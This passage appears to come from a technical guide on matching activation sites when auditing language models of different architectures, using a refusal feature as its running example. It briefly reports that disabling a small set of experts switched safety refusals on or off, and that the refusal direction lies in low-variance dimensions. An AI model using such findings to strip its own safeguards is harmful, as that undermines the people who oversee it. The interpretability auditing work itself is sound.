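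Outliers can also distort the rescaling. The root-mean-square length in this batch is 33, while a typical token has length 10. Suppose all of B's activations have length 10. If the auditor scales both models to a root-mean-square length of 1, ordinary tokens end up with length 0.3 in A and 1 in B. A shared feature then gets a ratio of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Scaling by the median length instead avoids this.

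Even with the median, the outlier can still dominate the loss. To prevent this, the auditor can mask outlier activations, as at least one published crosscoder comparison did, or divide each token's error by the squared length of its activation. The auditor should treat both models the same way and report reconstruction scores separately for ordinary tokens.

A refusal feature could be among the first features a dictionary misses when its loss is badly weighted. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ranked the dimensions of the residual stream by variance and found the refusal direction of an instruction-tuned model in the lowest tenth. The same was true at all four token positions that carry the refusal signal in GPT-OSS-20B. Even without outliers, learning such a direction does little to reduce a dictionary's squared error.

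### Folding the gains into the next matrix

Researchers often simplify a model by moving the gains of a normalisation into the matrix that comes after it. If u = x / rms(x), then:

```
W (γ ⊙ u) = (W diag(γ)) u
```

Folding the normalisation gains into the next layer's weights leaves the model's predictions the same but changes the activation at the hook. If the normalised vector before gains is u = (1, 1) and the gains are γ = (3, 0.5), the hook records (3, 0.5) before folding and (1, 1) afterwards. Folding the gains in only one of the two models rescales that model's activations by different amounts along different axes, which a single scale factor can't undo.

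Folding is also common outside interpretability. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) folds RMSNorm weights into the next projection to make its architecture run faster, so a hook in optimised code may record different values from a hook in the reference code.

Gains can also make activations at different depths look less alike than they are. In the pre-norm, both-sides and output-only models it covers, *LayerRoPE* found that the gains around the MLP vary systematically with depth, in both size and direction. Comparing Norm(h′) at block 16 of A with Norm(h′) at block 24 of B therefore mixes differences in the stream with differences in the gains. The auditor should compare h′ or the folded version to study the stream, and the unfolded version to study what the MLP's own weights receive.

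Output gains are harder to fold into adjacent weights. In B, the division by rms comes between W_O and γ, so multiplying W_O by γ would change the rms and therefore the result. In a post-norm model, the gains apply to the stream itself, which every later block also carries forward, so they can't be folded into a single next matrix.

### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models have no single residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with n parallel streams, usually four, and learn how each sublayer reads from them and writes to them. If X is a matrix with one stream per row, and F is an attention or MLP sublayer with its input normalisation, the update is:

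```
X_next = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)
```

H_pre mixes the streams into one vector of normal width for the sublayer. H_post sets how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. All three depend on the token.

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found that unrestricted mixing could amplify signals up to about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model. Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps the entries of the mixing matrix H_res non-negative and makes every row and column sum to 1. According to the machine-learning author Raschka, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash use mHC with four streams. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses mHC as the default backbone for Engram, the lookup memory it adds to a transformer.

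An auditor comparing such a model with A has three main options: concatenate the streams, average them, or read H_pre X, the vector that the next sublayer receives before normalisation.

Averaging has a good mathematical justification in mHC. Because the columns of H_res sum to 1, mixing leaves the average unchanged, and only the sublayer's write alters it:

```
avg(X_next) = avg(X) + avg(H_post) · F(H_pre X)
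```

The average therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which each write has its own weight. This is approximate in practice, because the software uses repeated adjustment to make the columns sum to 1. Xie and colleagues measured deviations of up to a factor of about 1.6 over many layers. If the columns are not constrained to sum to 1, the equation does not hold at all.

The average can still omit information that the model uses. If one stream holds the refusal direction d and another holds −d, they cancel in the average, but a sublayer that reads mainly from the first stream receives d. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) makes this problem worse by training different streams towards different objectives.

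Two studies from 2026 examine how much the streams differ in trained models. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a crosscoder at every second layer of a small four-stream model, using the streams as its inputs. They assigned each feature to the stream in which its direction vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to a single stream, which also supplied most of the sublayers' input and received most of their output.

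The dominant stream also had much longer activations, which weakens the feature count as evidence. A feature's direction tends to be longer in the stream with longer activations, as in the comparison of A with a longer B, so the count partly measures length unless the researchers rescale the streams first. However, the imbalance in reading and writing also suggests that this stream dominates, and that evidence does not depend on the crosscoder.

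Alimaskina and colleagues also found that the streams hardly mix after the first few layers. When they fixed most of the mixing matrices to the identity in a medium-sized model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on OpenWebText improved slightly, from 26.22 to 25.93. In a larger model, it barely changed on OpenWebText but rose from 50.95 to 55.15 on the C4 dataset. An auditor can therefore follow one stream through such a model with some confidence. But swapping the streams along with their weights gives the same model, so the numbering is arbitrary and it makes no sense to match stream 2 in one model with stream 2 in another.

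*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger mHC model, with 781 million parameters. Its four streams formed two groups in the middle layers, based on their similarity under CKA. Peng and colleagues then set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Although streams 1 and 3 were relatively similar, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. Streams 0 and 2 could each compensate for most of the loss of the other.

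In this model every stream repaired more than half of the damage in every pairing, which does not fit the pattern of one stream dominating. The models differ in size, training data and the exact form of mHC, so either pattern may appear in a new model. Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the dominance by starting the streams with slightly different scales. The auditor should measure the balance between the streams before dropping or averaging any of them.

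To compare layers, Peng and colleagues concatenated the streams and found two stretches of similar layers, one early and one from the middle to late in the model. Concatenation loses no information, and a crosscoder can handle vectors of different lengths, so it is the safest choice for testing whether a feature is present anywhere. But it quadruples storage, and a dominant stream will account for most of the squared error unless the auditor rescales the streams.

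H_pre X has the same role as h in A, so it is the natural site for examining what information a particular sublayer receives. It can miss a feature in a stream that this sublayer does not read but a later one does. It is also the wrong place for steering, because a direction added to H_pre X directly reaches only one sublayer. For an effect comparable to steering h in A, the auditor has to add the direction to the streams.

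### When each sublayer makes its own mix

Attention residuals drop the running sum. Each sublayer instead takes a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, as the Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, describes:

```
input to sublayer l = Σ α_i v_i        for i = 0 … l − 1
α = softmax over i of  q_l · Norm(v_i)
```

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of sublayer i, and q_l is a learned vector. The weights α_i sum to 1 and differ from token to token. In a standard residual stream, every v_i has a weight of 1.

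In this design, the attention and MLP inputs each have their own weights, so the MLP's input is not the attention sublayer's input plus a. In a 16-block model, the Kimi Team found that MLPs relied mostly on the most recent outputs, while attention drew on a wider range of earlier ones. Hooks before attention and before the MLP can therefore record considerably different values, even in the same block.

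Larger models use a variant that needs fewer resources. It sums the outputs within groups of neighbouring sublayers and applies the learned weights to those sums. The Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model has 27 transformer blocks in nine groups of three. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has groups of four.

Standard tools can mislead an auditor on the grouped variant. In the Kimi Team's example code, the activation that passes from one transformer block to the next is the running total of the current group, which resets at the start of each group. If the last block of a group writes the refusal feature, a hook on the next block's output would no longer find it, although all later sublayers can still retrieve it from the finished group's total. An auditor comparing this model with a standard baseline, where the feature stays in the stream, would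 report a difference that does not exist.

The restart also shows up in the scale of the activations. The Kimi Team found that the size of the block outputs grew steadily with depth in a pre-norm baseline, but rose and fell in a bounded, repeating pattern in the grouped variant. A single scale factor for the whole model would therefore fit poorly.

| What to read | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals | Suitable for |
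|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | all n streams | the embedding, finished group totals and the current total | testing whether the information is present |
| Average or sum | average of the streams | embedding plus all outputs, with equal weights | a rough first comparison with a standard stream |
| Next sublayer's input | H_pre X | the weighted mix | testing what one sublayer can use |

The equal-weight sum reproduces what a hook would have recorded in a standard residual stream, but no sublayer in a model with attention residuals receives that sum. Both sets of experiments on trained streams concern hyper-connections, so these recommendations are based only on the equations for attention residuals.

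### How software hides the differences

Dumas describes the two main approaches to giving every model the same interface in interpretability libraries. TransformerLens reimplements each architecture with its own hooks, which makes names consistent but can introduce small numerical differences from the original model. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, which preserves the model's exact behaviour but leaves module names different across model families. The nnterp library adds uniform names to NNsight, so `mlps_output[5]`, for example, works for Llama, GPT-J and Gemma.

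The same name can refer to different sites in different models and libraries. In Hugging Face's code for Llama, the output of the `mlp` module is added directly to the stream, but in Gemma 2 and 3 a separate module normalises it first. The older TransformerLens implementation places `hook_mlp_out` after that normalisation. Two researchers who report on "the MLP output" of Gemma 2 may therefore have studied different activations. TransformerLens can also fold the normalisation gains when it loads a model, which changes the values at the normalised inputs.

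A library update can change what the same line of code records, as a 2025 update to Hugging Face's Transformers did. Before version 4.54, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tuple, a list-like container whose first item was the activation tensor. Dumas reports that they have since returned the tensor itself. Code that takes item 0 of the output used to get the activations for every prompt in the batch, but now gets only those for the first prompt. The values still look plausible, and many later operations run on them without an error.

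nnterp's automatic tests caught the problem on the day of the release. When a model loads, they check that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1 if the user has enabled them, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that a subtle error in identifying a module may get through. For example, the tests can miss a hook that records Gemma's raw MLP output instead of the normalised version, because both have the same shape and changing either affects the predictions.

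The auditor can test the site directly by comparing the hooked outputs with the change in the stream:

```
next h − h = (hooked attention output) + (hooked MLP output)
```

For A, this should hold to within rounding error, which can be noticeable on tokens with very large activations. For B, it holds only if both hooks come after the output normalisation. It fails for post-norm models. Hyper-connections and attention residuals need their own update equations.

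This test can't distinguish a sequential block from a parallel one, since both add a + m to the stream. The auditor can distinguish them by running the MLP on h and on h + a, applying the MLP's own normalisation to each input first, and checking which result matches the recorded output.

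## Which sites correspond when one model uses mixture-of-experts layers?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) block replaces the single MLP of a dense block with several MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Attention and the residual stream work as they do in a dense block, so an auditor can still compare the two designs at the input and output of the MLP or its MoE replacement. Between those points, the MoE block has sites with no counterpart in a dense block.

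### The sites in an MoE layer

The equations below follow Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, with the addition of a shared expert, which some models run on every token:

```
x      = Norm(h′)                               input to router and experts
s      = W_r x                                  router scores
g_i    = softmax(s)_i  if expert i is among the top k,  otherwise 0
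n_i    = Swish(W_gate,i x) ⊙ (W_up,i x)         hidden units of expert i
E_i(x) = W_down,i n_i                           output of expert i
y      = Σ g_i E_i(x) + E_shared(x)             combined output
```

| Site | Counterpart in a dense block |
|---|---|
| Input x | MLP input |
| Router scores s | none |
| Hidden units n_i of one expert | none |
| Expert output E_i(x), before weighting | none |
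| Expert output g_i E_i(x), after weighting | none |
| Combined output y | MLP output |
| Residual stream after the block | residual stream after the block |

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes for three open models:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts chosen per token | Hidden units per routed expert | Shared expert |
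|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 704 | one, with 2,112 hidden units |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | none |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert runs on one token in 16 on average. A crosscoder needs an activation from both models on every token, so using a single expert's output would discard most of the tokens.

The hidden units do have a rough counterpart if the auditor combines all the experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) shows that a standard MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP whose hidden vector is mostly zeros. To build that vector, the auditor multiplies each expert's hidden units by that expert's router weight and concatenates the results. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vector has 98,304 entries, of which at most 6,144 are non-zero on any token. This gives the two models the same kind of site, but it doesn't identify which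 hidden unit in one matches which in the other.

Whether an expert's output is recorded before or after weighting also matters. If an expert with a router weight of 0.1 outputs 4d, it adds only 0.4d to the combined output. A high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution either, because the expert may output a vector near zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore use the length of an expert's weighted output to find its most typical texts. In model B, the extra normalisation comes after the sum, so expert i's contribution to the stream is γ ⊙ g_i E_i(x) / rms(y). All experts share one rms, as with attention heads.

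Router scores have no counterpart in a dense model, but they can still matter in an audit. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites work in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched safety refusals on or off. A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model could therefore share a refusal feature in the residual stream even though the mixture-of-experts model produces it partly through routing. SAE features also capture much of the information behind the routing. Lasy and colleagues used them to predict which experts GPT-OSS-20B would select, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73.

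### Why routing boundaries are a problem for transcoders

In an MoE layer, a tiny change in the input can change which experts process it, which makes the combined output hard for a transcoder to predict. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) lists the routing of nearly identical inputs to different experts as one way MoE layers fail to specialise.

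Suppose the input has two coordinates, t and a. The router picks expert 1 when t is positive and expert 2 when t is negative, with a weight of 1 in both cases. The coordinate a measures how strongly the text mentions a dangerous chemical. Expert 1 writes 3a along the refusal direction d, and expert 2 writes −a.

| Input (t, a) | Expert | Output along d |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| (−0.1, 2) | 2 | −2 |
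| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The first two inputs are only 0.2 apart, but their outputs differ by 8. A skip transcoder with one feature can fit all four rows:

```
f      = ReLU(10t + a − 1)
output = 4f − a
```

Away from the boundary, however, the transcoder makes large errors. At (1, 2) it returns 42, although expert 1 still writes 6. Subtracting four times a second feature, ReLU(10t − 1), corrects this input, but the transcoder then returns 7 at (−0.1, 5), where expert 2 writes −5. The auditor can keep adding features or making them steeper, but this reduces sparsity, and the features will then partly describe the router's boundary.

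Some transcoders use features whose activations can jump. A JumpReLU feature, for example, stays at zero until its input passes a threshold θ, then jumps to θ. This jump is the same size everywhere on the boundary, whereas the jump in the example is 8 when a is 2 and disappears when a is 0. TopK transcoders, which keep only the k most active features, are more flexible because each feature's threshold depends on the other features.

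With several experts per token, crossing a boundary usually replaces only the lowest-ranked expert in the selection. If the router ranks experts by their weights, expert p gives way to expert q at the point where both have the same weight g, and the output changes by:

```
g (E_q(x) − E_p(x))
```

With g = 0.05, the jump of 8 in the example would shrink to 0.4. A single transcoder may therefore work reasonably well on a model that uses many experts per token, especially if a shared expert supplies much of the output.

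In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoder features with the 131,584 neurons in the MoE layer of block 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They counted a neuron as represented if some transcoder feature had nearly the same input and output directions. The transcoder represented only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when its training started from the neurons' directions. In a dense layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about three features per neuron represented 78% of the neurons.

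Routing boundaries are only one possible cause of this gap. Each routed expert in the Qwen model runs on one token in 32, so its neurons get far less training data. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons whose features fire often were more likely to be represented. The dense transcoder also had more features per neuron and twice as many active features per token.

### One dictionary per expert

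Training a separate dictionary for each expert avoids the boundaries, because the router has already chosen the expert. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, did this at block 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They gave each of the 128 routed experts a dictionary of 512 features, with at most four active at once. Each token used only the dictionaries of the experts the router selected for it, for a total of up to 32 active features. The SAEs took each expert's output before weighting, summing and normalisation. The transcoders predicted the same output from x, the input that all experts share. The router weights were used only in the training loss.

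Bistras and Johnson compared this design with three others. Two ignored the expert's identity and chose a dictionary by router rank, so the top-ranked expert always used the first dictionary. The third kept one dictionary per expert but shuffled which expert used which dictionary for every sequence. The scores below are the share of variance explained in the experts' weighted outputs.

| Dictionary chosen by | Stored features | SAE | Transcoder |
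|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 65,536 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| router rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| router rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| expert, shuffled for each sequence | 65,536 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

A transcoder chosen by rank has to infer from x which expert ran, whereas an SAE receives that expert's output. If the boundary argument is right, ignoring expert identity should therefore hurt transcoders more. The wide dictionaries fit this prediction, trailing by 0.038 as SAEs and 0.085 as transcoders, but the narrow ones trail by about 0.06 in both cases.

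Part of the advantage also comes from geometry. An expert in Gemma 4 has 704 hidden units, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, and its dictionary only has to cover that subspace rather than all 2,816 dimensions of the stream. In GPT-OSS-20B each expert has as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so this advantage could disappear. Bistras and Johnson trained on only ten million tokens at one layer and did not test whether the features are interpretable. They also did not compare their dictionaries with a single dictionary trained on the combined output, the comparison an auditor would most want to see.

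An expert has no single counterpart in the dense model, which makes comparison harder still. At one block, the auditor would have to match up to 128 sets of features in the MoE model with one set in the dense model. Lasy and colleagues found little sign that each expert handles one subject, which would have made matching easier. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, these features fell into 11.3 of about 50 groups on average, compared with 16.6 for a random choice. One expert they describe ran on C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as on spices and herbs.

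The neurons that contribute most to the output on one subject are also spread over several experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models by their contribution to the output on text about a given subject, taking router weights into account. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same subject, but by only 15–24% between different subjects. Even when only the top 1% of neurons were counted, the 10% of experts containing the most of them held only 53–84% of them.

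Herbst and colleagues take a more favourable view of experts as units. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and report high scores for these descriptions. Lasy and colleagues point out that this evaluation used equal numbers of active and inactive examples, which makes high scores easier to reach. Even if experts do specialise in this way, the dense MLP has to perform all of these tasks itself, so no single expert corresponds to the whole MLP.

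The auditor can still use dictionaries for individual experts by mapping their features to the combined output y. If feature j of expert i has activation f_j and direction d_j, it contributes g_i f_j d_j to y. The sum of these contributions across all features and experts approximates y, which has a counterpart in the dense model.

The shared expert belongs in that sum. Bistras and Johnson left it out because their dictionaries cover only routed experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how neurons influenced Gemma 4 26B-A4B's predictions on 23 short prompts and found that, in most layers, the routed experts together accounted for at most about half of the influence. They caution that this may partly reflect their tracing method. It would be equally wrong to pair the shared expert alone with the dense MLP just because both run on every token, since the routed experts supply the rest of the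 write.

### A five-layer MoE model against a dense one

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer MoE model and a five-layer dense model from scratch, with the same number of parameters active per token. Both models trained for two epochs on a dataset of about a billion tokens, split equally between arXiv papers, code and simple English stories. The MoE model had an extra loss term to spread tokens evenly over the experts. To compare the models, Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both.

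A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. To correct this, they reserved part of the dictionary for shared features and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models. They also gave these features a lower sparsity penalty, about 0.7 times the penalty for other features, because the ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 used in earlier work on fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions. The final crosscoder also used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, and it explained about 87% of the variance.

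| Feature type | Number | Share of total | How often the features fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE only | 910 | 4% | more often than shared features |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% | less often than shared features |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | |

Chaudhari and colleagues read this as evidence that the MoE model learned fewer but more specialised features. If anything, the firing rates are evidence against specialisation, because a specialised feature should fire on fewer tokens. The researchers did not examine what the features respond to, so it remains unclear whether the features are more specialised.

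The correction rests on a doubtful assumption. Two models trained separately from scratch have no reason to use the same coordinates, so even a truly shared feature can have unrelated directions in them. A cosine near zero is therefore not evidence against sharing, and forcing the directions to be equal can create new features. Suppose that a concept has direction (1, 0) in the MoE model and (0, 1) in the dense model:

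| | MoE model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| True direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Best common direction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| What is left over | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

A second feature can supply the remainder, and its two directions are exact opposites. One concept would then appear in the crosscoder as two shared features. This may explain why Chaudhari and colleagues found features with a cosine near −1 among those classed as shared.

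The labels for exclusive features are also loose. A feature counts as exclusive to the dense model if its direction vector in the MoE model is at most 60% as long as the one in the dense model, so it may still contribute substantially to both. The scores did not separate clearly into three groups, so a different threshold would change the counts. A difference in the typical size of the two models' activations would also change them, and Chaudhari and colleagues do not report rescaling the activations.

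A useful control would be a crosscoder for two dense models trained from different random starting weights. Any exclusive features it found could not come from MoE layers. Without that control, the results don't show how many of the 4,136 exclusive features come from the difference in design and how many from separate training.

The study also avoids the problem of matching depth, because both models have five layers and block 3 has the same position in each. Their training data are also the same. A large MoE model and its dense baseline often differ in depth, width and training data, and a feature may form over many blocks. A crosscoder can probably still reconstruct both designs well from block outputs for such pairs. The finding that MoE models have fewer exclusive features needs a larger test before an auditor can rely on it.

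### Which sites published dictionaries use

Most published SAEs for large MoE models read the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team, covers every layer of two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and five dense ones. Because the stream has the same form in both designs, the same training pipeline could work for all seven. Andy Arditi's SAEs on Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page also read the stream after each block, as does the crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on GPT-OSS-20B.

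For the MoE models, the Qwen Team also released wider dictionaries, with 64 features per dimension of the stream instead of 16, to capture more fine-grained features. An auditor who compares one of these with a dense model's dictionary would find extra features in the MoE model because its dictionary is larger. *Qwen-Scope* also contains better-matched pairs, such as Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models have a stream of 2,048 dimensions, and each has an SAE with about 32,000 features, 50 active per token. The dense model has 28 blocks and the MoE model has 48, so the auditor still has to match the layers.

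SAE releases do not always document the hook site. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. The file names in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* release give the layer as 37, but neither page specifies whether the SAEs read the residual stream or a sublayer's output. Goodfire also found tokens with unusually large activations towards the end of R1's stock opening phrase, whereas other models usually have them at the start of a response. Masking only the first token would therefore miss them in R1.

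Transcoders and dictionaries for individual experts are rarer. The examples from Shabalin and Piotrowski and from Bistras and Johnson each cover only one layer, so they can't yet replace the residual stream for comparing whole models.

### Dense first blocks and model size

Many MoE models do not use experts in every block. DeepSeek-V3 has dense MLPs in its first few blocks, and the models in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) have one only in the first block. In these blocks, the MLP's input, hidden units and output are the same kinds of site as in a dense model, and there are no routing boundaries for a transcoder to handle. The auditor should check each block's type before choosing a site, because code that looks for a router in every block will fail on the dense ones.

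*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces those early dense MLPs with MoE layers that choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. Such a layer always sends the word "bomb" to the same experts, so a jump there can come from a change of token but not from a change of context. A transcoder for this kind of layer has to recover the token's identity from the MLP input, which is probably easiest in the earliest blocks.

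The choice of dense baseline depends on whether models are matched by active or total parameters. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters but activates 3.8 billion for each token. Its closest dense relative is E4B by active parameters, with an effective 4.5 billion, and the 31B model by total parameters. Matching active parameters keeps the computation per token similar, while matching total parameters keeps the amount the model can store similar. E4B also adds separate embeddings at each layer, so it differs from the MoE model in more than its MLPs.

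Herbst and colleagues tested whether single neurons in experts represent concepts more cleanly than neurons in dense MLPs. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, mostly pairing models by active parameters, they found that neurons in experts did represent concepts more cleanly. The result held when they matched total parameters instead, comparing OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, with the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't seem to explain the difference.

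However, their method favours the MoE models. They tested every expert in every layer and kept the best, so an MoE model had many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A fairer comparison would test the dense MLP on the same tokens.

An auditor who can run two baselines should compare the MoE model with both a smaller and a larger dense model. If a feature is missing from the smaller dense model but present in the larger one, total capacity is a more likely explanation than routing. If it is missing from both, the MoE layers become a more likely explanation, provided the auditor has also looked for the feature at neighbouring depths.

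## Which sites correspond when the attention mechanism differs?

Attention variants differ mainly in how a token gets information from earlier tokens. In almost all of them the sublayer still ends with one vector as wide as the residual stream, which the block adds to the stream. Standard attention gets there as follows, where x is the normalised input:

```
q, k, v = W_Q x, W_K x, W_V x            query, key and value, for each head
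head_i  = Σ softmax(q·k / √d) v          over the current and earlier tokens
z       = all heads, concatenated
a       = W_O z                          attention output
```

A head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages their values, giving most weight to the best matches.

### Shared keys and different head counts

Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values from it. Both save memory and keep the sites z and a.

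Keys and values are poor sites for comparing models because models share them in different ways. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 32 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. Most Gemma 4 models use the keys as values in their full-attention layers, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 reuses keys and values across layers, so the keys that block 20 uses may come from an earlier block.

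The concatenated head outputs z are a better site, but the number and size of the heads vary between models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 blocks of 8 heads, with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 blocks of 32 heads. No head in one model has a set counterpart in the other. The width of z can also differ from that of the residual stream, as in Muse Glimmer, where z has 4,096 dimensions and the stream has 6,656.

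The projected output a avoids this problem, and the auditor loses little by using it, because any part of z that W_O discards never reaches the rest of the model. The auditor does lose the split by head. In model B, the vector to read is the one after the extra output normalisation.

### Before or after the gate

Gated attention multiplies the heads' outputs by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

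```
z′ = z ⊙ sigmoid(W_g x)
a  = W_O z′
```

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried gates at five positions and found that a gate between the heads and W_O worked best. The average gate value in their best variant was 0.116, so z, which is read before the gate, can differ greatly from what reaches W_O. If a head retrieves the name of a chemical with strength 10 and the gate is 0.02, only 0.2 remains. A dictionary trained on z would show a strong chemical feature that the gate has almost entirely suppressed.

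An ungated model's z corresponds to z′ in a gated model, because z′ is the vector W_O receives. Reading a instead avoids the choice between z and z′, unless the gate comes after W_O. The site before the gate is still useful for separating what a head retrieved from what the gate let through. Muse Glimmer has a gate in every attention layer, while the model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) has gates only in its sliding-window layers.

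Gates also reduce the outlier activations that distort dictionary training. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. When an auditor compares a gated model with an ungated baseline, very large activations are therefore likely to appear mainly in the baseline.

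### When the block at equal depth has the wrong kind of attention

Many recent models mix two kinds of attention layer. Full attention lets a token attend to every earlier token, while sliding-window attention limits it to the most recent ones, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Linear attention and state-space layers compress the sequence so far into a fixed-size recurrent state that they update at each token.

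Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, and an error of one selects the wrong kind of layer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts from one and lists the full-attention layers of Gemma 3 4B as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. *AnchorCredit* (2026) counts from zero and lists those of Gemma 4 E4B as 5, 11 and so on up to 41. The table counts from one. It also draws on *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which took Kimi K3's pattern from its released configuration, and on two studies of hybrid models, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) and *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025).

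| Model | Blocks | Full-attention blocks | Other blocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | sliding window, 1,024 tokens | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | every sixth | sliding window, 512 tokens | *AnchorCredit* |
| ZGCM-1 | 32 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | sliding window, 128 tokens | *ZGCM-1* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | every fourth | sliding window, 2,048 tokens | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
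| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | every fourth | linear attention | Zeng and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | every fourth and the last | linear attention | *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |
| Granite 4.0 1B and 7B | 40 | four in total | state-space | Zeng and colleagues |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | state-space | Michalak and Abreu |

Suppose that model A uses full attention in all 32 blocks. Model B uses it in every sixth of its 48 blocks and a sliding window of 1,024 tokens in the rest. Equal relative depth multiplies A's block number by 1.5:

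| Block in A | Equal depth in B | Attention there | Nearest full-attention block in B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | full | 18 | none |
| 13 | 19.5 | sliding window | 18 | 1.5 blocks |
| 14 | 21 | sliding window | 18 or 24 | 3 blocks |
| 15 | 22.5 | sliding window | 24 | 1.5 blocks |
| 16 | 24 | full | 24 | none |

The pattern repeats every four blocks of A, so three quarters of A's attention layers need a shift. Apart from A's first block, the largest shift is three blocks of B, which is about 6% of B's depth and equivalent to two blocks of A. The shift can be larger in models that don't end with full attention. The last four blocks of Gemma 3 4B all use a sliding window, so the match for another model's final full-attention layer has to move back four blocks.

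Whether to make the shift depends on how far back the token that triggers the feature is. Suppose the attention output of block 14 in A writes the refusal feature after reading the name of a chemical 5,000 tokens earlier. Block 21 of B can't read that token directly, so the auditor should check blocks 18 and 24. If the name is only 50 tokens back, block 21 can read it too, and the equal-depth match is reasonable. An auditor who tests only prompts shorter than the window will miss the main difference between the two kinds of layer.

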